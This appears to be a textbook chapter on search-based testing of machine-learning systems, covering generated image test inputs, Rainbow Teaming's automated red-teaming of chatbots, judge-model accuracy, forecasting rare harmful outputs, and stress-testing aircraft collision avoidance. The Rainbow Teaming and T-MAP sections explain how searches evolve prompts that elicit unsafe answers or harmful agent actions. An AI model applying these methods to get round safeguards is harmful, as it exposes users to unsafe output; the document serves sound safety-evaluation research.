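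The search creates 25 variants of a seed's latent vector and keeps those with the smallest gap between the classifier's confidence in the expected class and its next-highest confidence. It combines and mutates these until the classifier makes a mistake, for up to 250 rounds, and clips every latent value to the range observed in training. The team started from 100 seeds for each model and task, discarded those the classifier already got wrong, and had two of 364 assessors judge each failure. For the larger of two mutation sizes, the table shows how many failures the assessors confirmed as valid with the label unchanged, out of all failures found.

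| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Diffusion produced the most failures on house numbers but the fewest usable tests, so counting failures alone would wrongly make it the best choice there. With the smaller mutation size, it found only 66 failures on house numbers, but 15 were usable. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger mutations generally reduce validity or change labels, and on handwritten digits the larger size gave more usable tests with all three models. A tester would therefore have to try both sizes on a small sample before choosing.

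Diffusion models use more computing time than GANs but save human time. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model took about 1.9 seconds to generate an image and the GAN took 1.7 milliseconds. At 25 images a round, the average search would spend about 11 minutes generating images with the diffusion model and one second with the GAN. But a person would have to inspect about 14 of the GAN's failures to find one usable test, compared with two or three of the diffusion model's.

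Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied a setting that trades diversity for validity within a single GAN. Truncation moves a latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 < \psi \le 1.$$

With ψ = 0.6, a vector that was 2 units from the average ends up 1.2 units away. Images near the average look more typical and more like one another. For each setting, the team collected 25 images that changed the classifier's answer and asked two people whether each was a valid example of its original class. A "yes" therefore meant both that the image was valid and that its original label still applied. These are the results for handwritten digits when the search blended each image with one from a rival class. Diversity is the average perceptual distance between the confirmed images.

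| Truncation | Confirmed, out of 25 | Diversity | Seeds tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ψ = 1) | 11 | 0.194 | 504 |
| ψ = 0.8 | 16 | 0.215 | 461 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 20 | 0.152 | 455 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 17 | 0.143 | 448 |
| Adaptive | 15 | 0.252 | 161 |

Moving from no truncation to ψ = 0.6 raised the number of confirmed failures from 11 to 20 and cut diversity by about a fifth. With 25 images per setting, that increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 20 and the 17 found at another setting easily could be, so the evidence that 0.6 is the best value is weak.

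The adaptive version lowers ψ separately for each seed until the image is acceptable, so it can use seeds that a fixed setting would discard. It found 15 confirmed failures from 161 seeds, or about one in 11, compared with one in 23 at ψ = 0.6, and those failures were also the most diverse. On CIFAR-10, however, 13 of the adaptive version's 25 images were confirmed failures, the same as with no truncation, and it needed nearly as many seeds. A fixed ψ of 0.5 produced 16 confirmed failures and needed fewer than half as many seeds, but reduced diversity from 0.424 to 0.338.

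## How Rainbow Teaming generates prompts for language models

A chatbot has to handle whatever people type, so nearly any text is a valid test. It is harder to generate texts that differ in ways that matter. TensorFuzz changed text one character at a time, which usually only misspells a word. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used another language model to rewrite whole prompts.

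Rainbow Teaming also changes the oracle and the coverage criterion. The oracle is a judge model, a language model that picks the worse of two responses. The tool measures coverage by counting categories of prompt, such as the subject of a request and the style of its wording, so the tester needs no access to neurons. In the main experiments, a failure is a harmful, offensive or toxic response.

### Keeping the best prompt in each cell

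Rainbow Teaming adapts MAP-Elites, a search algorithm that Mouret and Clune published in 2015. The tester chooses some features of a prompt and divides each into categories, which together form a grid. Each cell holds the most effective prompt found so far for its combination of categories. The search compares prompts only within a cell, so it keeps prompts of different kinds, whereas a search for the single most effective prompt tends to return many versions of one successful prompt.

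Each pass of the search has five steps.

1. Rainbow Teaming picks a parent prompt from the grid at random, with equal chances for all.
2. It picks a target cell, favouring cells whose current prompt is weak.
3. A mutator model rewrites the parent to fit the target cell, with one rewrite for each feature.
4. Rainbow Teaming discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's.
5. The model under test answers the new prompt. The judge compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the prompt with the worse answer stays.

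Language models can favour whichever answer comes first, so the judge makes the comparison several times in both orders and the majority decides.

For the second step, each cell z has a fitness F(z) between 0 and 1. This is the probability, according to a safety classifier called Llama Guard, that the answer to the cell's prompt is unsafe. The chance of targeting the cell is proportional to

$$e^{-F(z)/t},$$

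where t was 0.1 in the safety experiments. (The published pseudocode omits the minus sign, but the paper describes a bias towards low fitness.)

### A two-by-two grid by hand

Suppose the grid has two subjects, fraud and hate, and two styles, slang and role play. Three cells already hold prompts, P1 to P3, with fitness values made up for this example.

| | Slang | Role play |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | P1, 0.3 | P2, 0.7 |
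| Hate | P3, 0.1 | empty |

If the empty cell counts as 0, the search targets it with a probability of about 70%, P3's cell with about 26%, P1's with about 4%, and P2's with less than 0.1%. But P2 is as likely as any other prompt to be the parent, so the search can still use what made P2 effective.

Suppose the search targets the empty cell with P2 as the parent. The mutator keeps the role play and changes the subject from fraud to hate. The result, P4, enters the cell without a comparison. Next, the mutator rewrites P4 in slang to make P5. The judge finds the answer to P5 worse than the answer to P3, so P5 replaces P3. Finally, the mutator rewrites P5 to be about fraud. The model under test refuses to answer, so P1 keeps its place.

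| | Slang | Role play |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | P1, 0.3 | P2, 0.7 |
| Hate | P5, 0.8 | P4, 0.6 |

P5 descends from P2 but shares neither its subject nor its style. Samvelyan and colleagues call intermediate prompts like P4 stepping stones. The grid is now full, so coverage is 100%. If a separate classifier labels the answers to P2, P4 and P5 unsafe, the attack success rate is 75%. An ordinary user would get unsafe answers far less often, because the rate covers only prompts that have survived a competition.

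### Results on the models of 2023 and 2024

The safety experiments combined ten kinds of risk with ten styles, giving 100 cells. Meta's Llama 2 70B was both mutator and judge. After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts drew answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B that GPT-4 classified as unsafe. The rate was about 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Developers have since replaced these small models several times, so the rates are now of historical interest.

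The comparison with two simpler searches is still informative. One search wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other rewrote prompts only within their own cells. Rainbow Teaming beat both on Llama 2-chat 7B, which suggests that reusing old prompts helps and that moving them between cells helps further.

Rainbow Teaming also searched for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B got wrong, using the larger 70B model's answers for comparison. This is differential testing in which the tester trusts one network more than the other. Rainbow Teaming filled 97% of the cells in a grid of topics, question words and lengths, compared with 90% for a search that started from scratch each time.

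The generated prompts were useful for training, but the size of the improvement depended on how the team measured it. They fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B on 1,200 of the prompts, paired with safe refusals. On 300 prompts held back from the same searches, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. A new search against the fine-tuned model still reached an attack success rate of 39%. The 300 prompts were effective against the original model, so testing with them could not reveal which new prompts would work against the fine-tuned one.

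### What a full grid covers

A full grid covers only the categories that its designers named. The ten risks in the safety experiments include fraud, self-harm and terrorism, but not breaches of privacy or wrong medical advice. A model could fail badly in either area even when the grid is full. Each test is also a single prompt and answer, which leaves out the multi-turn situations that Petri, a later tool, simulates. Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories as a limitation and suggest that future versions could discover categories automatically.

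A prompt may not belong to the cell that holds it, because Rainbow Teaming files each prompt under the categories requested from the mutator, and no classifier checks that the prompt fits them. For example, a prompt that was supposed to use slang but doesn't can still fill the slang cell. Llama Guard's success count includes an answer only if it violates the risk category of its cell, but there is no similar check for style.

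Different cells can also hold nearly identical prompts. Without the filter in the fourth step, the attack success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts' average overlap in wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Both grids had 100 cells, so a tester would not have noticed the repetition from the coverage or the success rate.

Even for well-chosen categories, a high percentage says little about the worst remaining failure. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, demonstrated this on an artificial grid of 576 cells, each with a known severity between 0 and 1. They let a search find cells and reduced the severity of each found cell to 0.0167, as if a developer had repaired it. With 96% of the cells repaired, the worst of the others still had a severity of 0.62. The average over all cells can be no higher than

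$$0.96 \times 0.0167 + 0.04 \times 0.62 \approx 0.04.$$

Coverage therefore limits the average, but Shihab and Afrin prove that no formula based on the covered share alone can limit the maximum. A tester would also need to know how far any possible attack can be from the nearest tested one, and how quickly severity can change over that distance. Nobody has a reliable measure of either for ordinary language.

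### Later grid searches

*RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises the original tool for storing only one prompt per cell and for spending so much computation on pairwise comparisons, since one pass takes four calls to the judge, two to the mutator and one to the model under test. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) searches over named strategies instead of the wording of prompts. This narrows the search, but a developer can read what each cell represents. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the grid and groups prompts by the similarity of their text. Testers then don't need to name categories in advance, but they lose the fixed total from which they could calculate a percentage.

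*Manifold of Failure* (2026) separately reports the share of cells filled, the number of cells with a serious failure, and the average severity. This is good practice because a prompt can fill a cell even if the model handles it well.

*T-MAP* (2026) applies the method to agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a file system. A test succeeds fully only if the agent carries out the harmful action in a sandbox, rather than just agreeing to it. With GPT-5-mini as the agent and an 8 × 8 grid, the final prompts succeeded fully in 57.8% of cells, averaged over five sets of tools, compared with 32.5% for a search modelled on Rainbow Teaming. T-MAP's search was also effective against models current in early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused more often. The sandboxes lacked the permission checks and user confirmations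 that real products usually have, which might have stopped many of these actions.

### How often judge models agree with people

Every success rate above depends on a classifier or a judge model. To check the ones they used, four of the Rainbow Teaming researchers labelled 100 answers as safe or unsafe. GPT-4 agreed with them 81% of the time and Llama Guard 78%. The researchers agreed with one another 83% of the time, so the paper treats both models as good substitutes for human evaluators.

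Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because most of the answers were unsafe. People labelled 70% of them unsafe and GPT-4 labelled 66%. Two evaluators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 56% of the answers. GPT-4's agreement with people was therefore a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and people's agreement with each other was only slightly higher. In cybersecurity, an automated evaluator classified all the generated attacks as successful, while human experts put the rate between 80% and 94%, depending on the model.

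The measured success rate can depend heavily on the classifier. When the team looked for prompts that elicited 100 specific harmful behaviours, Llama Guard counted 66 successes among 1,000 prompts, while another classifier counted 8. Rainbow Teaming scored higher than a rival method under both classifiers, but its absolute success rate is very uncertain. *MultiBreak* (2026) similarly found that success rates for the same models differed by about 30% between two newer judges.

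*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio as well as text, shows how errors can mislead even when agreement is high. Its judge agreed with people on 90.8% of 500 answers. It flagged 43 of the 314 safe answers by mistake and missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. If s is the true share of unsafe answers, h the share of those that the judge flags and f the share of safe answers that it flags, the reported rate is

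$$r = s\,h + (1-s)\,f.$$

Here h is 98.4% and f is 13.7%. The judge flagged 45.2% of answers as unsafe, fairly close to the true rate of 37.2%. But if a safer model gave unsafe answers only 2% of the time, a judge with the same error rates would flag 15.4%. Most of the flagged answers would then be false alarms, as can also happen with an accurate image classifier.

A search makes this worse because the judge evaluates many answers and can misjudge any of them. If the judge flags each safe answer independently with probability 13.7%, the probability that it flags at least one of ten is 77%. Samvelyan and colleagues saw a related effect when they used the Llama Guard score to choose which prompts to keep. The success rate rose when measured by Llama Guard but fell when measured by GPT-4, which suggests that the search had partly optimized for one classifier's score. This is a good reason to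 count successes with a different model from the one that guides the search.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined judges under these conditions. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods, used one judge to select answers that looked harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. People labelled only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better than guessing. For some harmful behaviours, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong, so a vote among them would not have helped.

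These figures are worse than a tester should expect over all answers. The first judge had removed the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right, and some of the attacks tried thousands of variations until that judge flagged an answer. The researchers labelled only flagged answers, so the study can't show how many harmful ones the first judge missed. The study still sampled the right kind of answers for a search like Rainbow Teaming, which keeps the answers that a judge rates worst. In *T-MAP*, by contrast, the judge's ratings of 96 agent runs had a correlation of 0.83 with people's. It may be easier to determine whether an agent sent an email than whether a paragraph is harmful.

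### Forecasting rare failures from a sample

Even with a perfect judge, a full grid would not show how often a model fails in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a random sample of prompts to predict the failures in a much larger set. The rule of three would use only the number of failures in the sample, while this method also uses how close each prompt came to causing one.

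Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce many different answers. Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability p(x) as the chance that an answer to prompt x shows the unwanted behaviour. If a prompt leads to 999 refusals and one harmful answer in 1,000 attempts, p(x) is about 0.001. When n users each send one prompt, the chance of at least one failure is

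$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr).$$

With 100,000 prompts that each have a probability of one in 100,000, this is about 63%, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

Some prompts are much more dangerous than others, so the forecast concentrates on the largest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the value that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the largest value to expect among n prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

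$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi + b, \qquad \psi = -\ln\bigl(-\ln Q(n)\bigr).$$

They estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest values in the sample, then extend the line. The method relies on extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values drawn from many distributions follow one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line on this scale. The team expects that pattern here because of an intuitive argument supported by experiments, but has not proved it.

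Under the formula, each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of Q by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 exceeds a probability of 0.0001, and one in 1,000 exceeds 0.001. The base-10 logarithms are −4 and −3, so the factor is 0.75. The next three tenfold increases give logarithms of −2.25, −1.69 and −1.27.

| Number of prompts, n | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | Sample |
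| 1,000 | 0.001 | Sample |
| 10,000 | 0.0056 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.021 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | Forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to the sample. If the second value had been 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 0.0056, nearly four times lower. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

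Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against larger sets, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the values of ψ in the sample, not just the highest. The table shows average errors as factors, converted from the logarithmic scale used in the paper. The last row is for samples of 1,000.

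| Quantity forecast | New method, typical error | Baseline, typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability among n prompts | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

The forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, but the errors were uneven. For the largest probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that such an error would make no practical difference. The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The new method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

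In most of these experiments, the team calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the network. They avoided judge models because a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000 would make every prompt appear to have a probability of at least 0.001, hiding the differences needed for the forecast. However, the calculation misses answers that give the same information in other words.

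In a smaller experiment, the team therefore sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. Forecasts of the largest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, although they extended to at most 10,000 prompts. When no sampled prompt had a probability above 0.5 but one in the larger set did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

More recent methods are meant to measure rare failures with less sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) combines a search for extreme cases with an estimate of how often they would occur under a chosen distribution of prompts. It reports results on answers that use excessive computing resources, for ten open models and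 two frontier models.

All the forecasts by Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the sample. This was true by design in the experiments, because the samples and the larger sets that stood in for deployment came from the same set of generated prompts. The larger sets were also at most 1,000 times the size of the samples, whereas popular chatbots receive billions of prompts. A developer could meet the assumption more closely by sampling real conversations from a trial release. Even then, new uses would change the mix of prompts. An attacker who rewrites each prompt after a refusal, much as Rainbow Teaming does, would also add prompts that are more likely to cause failures.

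## How an aircraft collision-avoidance system was stress-tested in simulation

Some failures take half a minute to develop, so a single image or prompt can't test for them. Collision-avoidance equipment on an airliner tracks nearby aircraft. About 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, it tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for simulated encounters in which prototypes of a new system, ACAS X, would fail. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

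*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that the designers of ACAS X wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how quickly pilots respond. They set a large penalty for a collision and smaller penalties for issuing or changing an instruction. An optimisation program worked backwards from the moment of collision, calculated the expected penalty for every instruction in every situation, and stored the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X looks up the current situation and chooses the instruction with the lowest expected penalty. It did not learn from examples as an image classifier does. The older system, TCAS, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand.

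Adaptive stress testing treats the system under test as a black box, so it works regardless of how the system was built. Researchers later applied the method to autonomous driving systems, language models and a neural network trained to balance a pole on a cart.

### The likeliest path to a failure

Testers can make almost any system fail if they allow absurd events, such as an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. This requires a disturbance model, which gives the probability p(x | s) of each outside event x when the simulation is in state s. The search looks for the disturbances that maximise

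$$\prod_{t} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in a failure.}$$

Each run receives a score, called a reward, that guides the search. The reward is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities, plus a bonus R if the run ends in a failure, or minus the distance d by which the run missed one. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable failure scores highest among the runs that fail. Subtracting d penalizes the other runs less the closer they came to failing, which steers the search toward failures.

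Suppose a pilot chooses a command three times. Each time, the pilot holds altitude with probability 0.9, climbs gently with probability 0.09, or climbs sharply with probability 0.01. The table compares three runs, with a bonus of 100 and distances in feet.

| Run | Commands | Probability | Log-probability | Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gentle, gentle, gentle | 0.0007 | −7.2 | Failure | 92.8 |
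| B | Hold, hold, sharp | 0.0081 | −4.8 | Failure | 95.2 |
| C | Hold, hold, hold | 0.729 | −0.3 | Misses by 400 feet | −400.3 |

Run B is about 11 times as probable as run A, even though run B contains the rarest single command. The bonus has to be large enough that any failure scores higher than any near miss. With no bonus and distances measured in miles, run C would score about −0.4 and rank highest.

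The team measured d as the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point. This distance is a useful guide but doesn't quite match the definition of a failure. Two aircraft 400 feet apart at the same altitude count as a near mid-air collision, while one passing 150 feet directly above another does not.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the most likely failure gives an upper bound on the probability of every other failure. The bound applies to each failure path separately, not to their combined probability. If run B were the most likely failure, ten other failure paths with a probability of 0.005 each would together be about six times as probable as run B. The most likely path may therefore belong to a kind of failure that is less common overall than another.

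### Searching with random-number seeds

The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with its internal state hidden, so the search could not save the state halfway through an encounter and return to it. Lee and colleagues instead had the search choose a random-number seed at each step. Unlike a fuzzer's seed, this is a number that sets the starting point of the simulator's random-number generator, which then determines what the pilots do next. The same seeds in the same order always produce the same encounter, so the search can return to any point by replaying the seeds from the beginning.

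The team used Monte Carlo tree search to choose the seeds. The tree starts from the beginning of the encounter, and each branch adds one more seed to the sequence. Each pass has four steps.

1. The search follows existing branches that look promising, sometimes adding a new seed along the way.
2. When it reaches a sequence that is not yet in the tree, it adds it.
3. It chooses the remaining seeds at random until the encounter ends.
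4. It uses the reward to update the average for every branch it followed.

At a point that the search has visited N times, it chooses the seed with the highest value of

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where Q is the seed's average reward, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and c controls how much the search explores. The team set c to 100. Suppose that one seed has averaged −300 over ten tries and another −340 over two. With N = 12, their values are about −250 and −229, so the search tries the second seed again despite its worse average. After more tries its advantage will shrink unless its average improves.

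There are too many possible seeds to try them all at each point, so the search limits how many it tries. With the team's settings, it tries about 25 different seeds in the first 100 visits to a point.

Adjacent seeds, such as 7 and 8, produce unrelated disturbances, so the search can't make a turn slightly tighter by changing the seed slightly. Instead, it keeps the start of a promising sequence and tries new continuations, much as AFL mutates inputs that have already reached new code. Because every seed draws its disturbance from the disturbance model, an event with a probability of one in a million will hardly ever come up. The search is therefore more likely to find failures that build up from several moderately unusual moves than failures that need one extremely rare move.

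### Failures with two and three aircraft

For the two-aircraft tests, the team took 100 starting positions from a statistical model of US air traffic, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar data. Both aircraft carried ACAS X. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots always obeyed instructions, responding after five seconds to a first instruction and after three seconds to a later one. The search controlled the pilots' turns and speed changes throughout, but controlled their vertical moves only when they were not following an instruction.

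With 2,000 passes per starting position, the search found a near mid-air collision from 18 of the 100 starting positions. In one, the aircraft crossed altitudes during the five-second delay, so the first pilot obeyed an instruction to climb when already below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot moved sharply in the wrong direction before complying, or two aircraft were about to pass safely when one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other. The team considered such flying very rare in practice.

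The 18% is much higher than the failure rate of ACAS X, mainly because the search strongly favours failures. A later prototype had a near mid-air collision in about 0.017% of nearly six million simulated encounters based on the same air-traffic model, though the test conditions may have differed.

For the three-aircraft tests, the team placed the aircraft at equal angles around a circle, all heading for the centre. The search ran 1,000 passes on each of 100 encounters and found failures in 25. This doesn't show how much harder three aircraft are to handle than two, because the two-aircraft tests used different starting positions and a different number of passes.

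The three-aircraft tests exposed a fault in how the aircraft coordinate. ACAS X sends messages between pairs of aircraft so that one climbs while the other descends. With three aircraft, one can receive contradictory messages, in which case it normally stays level while the others move around it. In some of the failures, all three received contradictory messages, were told to follow the same vertical speed, and got closer without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, so its rediscovery is good evidence that the search can find real design faults as well as unusual flying.

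Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with Monte Carlo sampling, which draws disturbances at random from the model. They ran both methods on the two-aircraft set-up, using a laptop and the same time limits. Tree search found more failures as the time limit increased, while Monte Carlo sampling found none at any limit they tried.

### Cases where only one system fails

A new system can be safer overall and still fail in situations that the old one handled. To look for these, the team ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS, and gave both the same random-number seeds. This is differential testing with a search aimed at disagreement, as in DeepXplore. Let e₁ and e₂ equal 1 if ACAS X and TCAS fail, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The reward is then

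$$R(e_1 - e_2) - (1-e_1)d_1 + (1-e_2)d_2 + \sum_t \left(\ln p_{1,t} + \ln p_{2,t}\right).$$

The search gives its highest score to paths where ACAS X fails, TCAS keeps the aircraft far apart and the disturbances in both simulators are likely. The team ran the search from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each. They then swapped the roles of the two systems and repeated the search.

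| System meant to fail | System meant to succeed | Failures among 27,000 paths | Starting positions that led to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

The team found it reassuring that TCAS had 39% more failures. The second column of counts is better evidence, because several paths from one starting position may be versions of the same failure. If both systems were equally easy to break, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about one time in 20. The result also agrees with much larger random simulations, in which ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS, depending on the set of encounters.

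The individual failures are more informative than the totals. ACAS X gives instructions later than TCAS, which helped it cut alerts by about half in one large simulation. But when aircraft were climbing or descending very fast, the delay sometimes left too little time to respond. In one case, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and TCAS avoided the failure by warning both pilots earlier. However, TCAS sometimes reversed its instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, and because the pilots responded late, the aircraft crossed again, up to three times in total.

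Two features of the method make these comparisons less exact. Once the systems give different instructions, the same seed can lead to different pilot behaviour in the two simulators, so luck may account for some of the difference. The reward also has no limit on d₂. If the team measured distance in feet, a path on which TCAS kept the aircraft an extra 100 feet apart would gain 100 points, but would lose only 92 for being 10⁴⁰ times less probable. The search may therefore select paths with large differences between the systems over more probable paths.

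### How far to trust the ranking

The ranking of failures depends on the disturbance model. In the made-up example, run B is more likely than run A, but if sharp climbs had a probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.01, run A would be more likely. Sharp manoeuvres are rare in radar data, so their probabilities are hard to estimate. The simulator also left out the early traffic warnings that pilots receive before any instruction. Lee and colleagues thought these warnings would make sudden manoeuvres even rarer than their model predicted.

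The ranking also leaves out how likely the starting position is, because the team fixed that position before each search. In one failure of ACAS X, the aircraft started out flying away from each other while turning towards each other, and the researchers were unsure how they could have got into that position.

Failures of different lengths are also hard to compare. Pilots' commands vary continuously, so the search uses probability densities, which depend on the units of measurement. If a disturbance were a vertical speed, changing from feet per minute to feet per second would multiply the density at every step by 60. This wouldn't change the ranking of two paths with the same number of steps, but it would multiply the density of a path 12 steps longer than another by an extra 60¹², or about 2 × 10²¹. The failures reported for two aircraft included one after 36 seconds, with a density of 5.3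 × 10⁻¹⁸, and one after 48 seconds, with a density of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. It would be risky to conclude from these densities that the second is 12 times as likely.

Small changes to the reward can also change which failure ranks first. Koren and colleagues describe a test of a rule-based car approaching a pedestrian crossing, in which the search controls the pedestrian and the sensor noise. Its reward uses each disturbance's Mahalanobis distance, which for a single quantity is the number of standard deviations from the average. The reward subtracts 4 points for one disturbance of four standard deviations and 6 points for three disturbances of two standard deviations each, so the search favors the single large one. But the log-density of a normal distribution falls with the square of the distance, so if all the other disturbances are average, the three smaller ones together are about seven times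 as likely as the large one.

The search always returns the best path it finds, whether or not that path contains a failure. For the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, the results don't show whether a failure was impossible or the search missed it. Koren and colleagues warn that the search can settle on a path that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Katz and colleagues note that formal methods, which use mathematics to cover every possible outcome, can guarantee that a system has no failures of a given kind. The guarantee holds only under the mathematical model's assumptions, and these methods are hard to apply to large systems.

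Despite these limits, the results helped the ACAS X developers and contributed to the case for certification. RTCA, the US standards body for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X as the replacement for TCAS in September 2018.

### Sampling many failure paths

Newer methods try to produce the full range of likely failures. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model to generate sequences of disturbances. They first simulated random disturbances and recorded how close each run came to failure. From these runs, the model learned to generate disturbances that would bring the system a requested distance from failure. They then requested smaller distances, simulated the new disturbances, retrained the model on the runs that came closest to failure, and repeated this until enough runs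 failed.

The researchers compared the method with a version of adaptive stress testing that used a learning algorithm other than tree search. The table gives results for a simulated lunar lander and for a system that stops an F-16 from hitting the ground. Coverage is the share of known failures with a generated failure close by.

| Method | Lander: runs that fail | Lander: coverage | F-16: runs that fail | F-16: coverage |
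|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing produced more failures, but nearly all were alike, as one would expect from a method that looks for the single most likely path. Measuring coverage requires a reference set of failures, which the team collected by random simulation. For the lander, this took two billion runs and about 520 days of processor time. Collecting such a set would be infeasible for a system with much rarer failures or a much slower simulator.

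*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to a car whose starting position varies. The car follows fixed rules and crosses a junction while another vehicle approaches from one of four directions. The diffusion model generates errors in the car's measurements of the other vehicle.

| Other vehicle comes from | Failures with random errors, per million runs | Failures with the diffusion model | Coverage |
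|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.3% | 80% |
| North | 757 | 0.48% | 90% |
| West | 21.7 | 0.94% | 43% |
| East | 92.5 | 1.6% | 78% |

The diffusion model made failures about 147,000 times as frequent in the south scenario but only six times as frequent in the north scenario, where training took 90 hours. In the west scenario, it missed more than half of the known range of failures.

The team made the measurement errors large enough to produce a reasonable number of collisions. If the published figures all use the same units, the position errors have a standard deviation of about 65 lane widths. The test is still useful for comparing sampling methods, but the failures it finds are for a car with very little information about where the other vehicle is.

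A sampler can also concentrate on one kind of failure. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), researchers first trained one diffusion model on failures involving vehicles from all four directions. Failures involving vehicles from the north were so common that they soon dominated the training data, and the model missed failures from the other directions. The researchers then trained a separate model for each direction, which works when testers know in advance which situations to separate.

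Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, aim to reduce the number of expensive simulations. Their diffusion model generates both the disturbances x and the system's resulting behaviour y. A second model learns from real simulations to give each pair a score S(x, y), which should be higher for likelier failures. The method then samples from

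$$p_\beta(x,y) \propto p(x,y)\,e^{\beta S(x,y)},$$

where p is the diffusion model's original distribution and β sets how strongly to favour high scores. Suppose that one pair in 100,000 is a failure, and that failures score 1 and everything else scores 0. With β = 10, each failure becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to the rest, so failures make up about 18% of the samples. But if 1% of the harmless pairs also score 1, the share of failures drops to about 0.1%.

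The diffusion model doesn't have to predict the system's behaviour accurately, so the failures it generates may not be real, and a tester has to confirm them in the actual simulator. Khandait and colleagues report that the method found failures as well as or better than leading alternatives on a set of standard benchmarks and a new one with a tractor and trailer. Testers can estimate a failure rate from its samples only if they correct for the weighting, as they must when they use dangerous simulated traffic to measure crash rates.

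## How dangerous simulated traffic is used to measure crash rates

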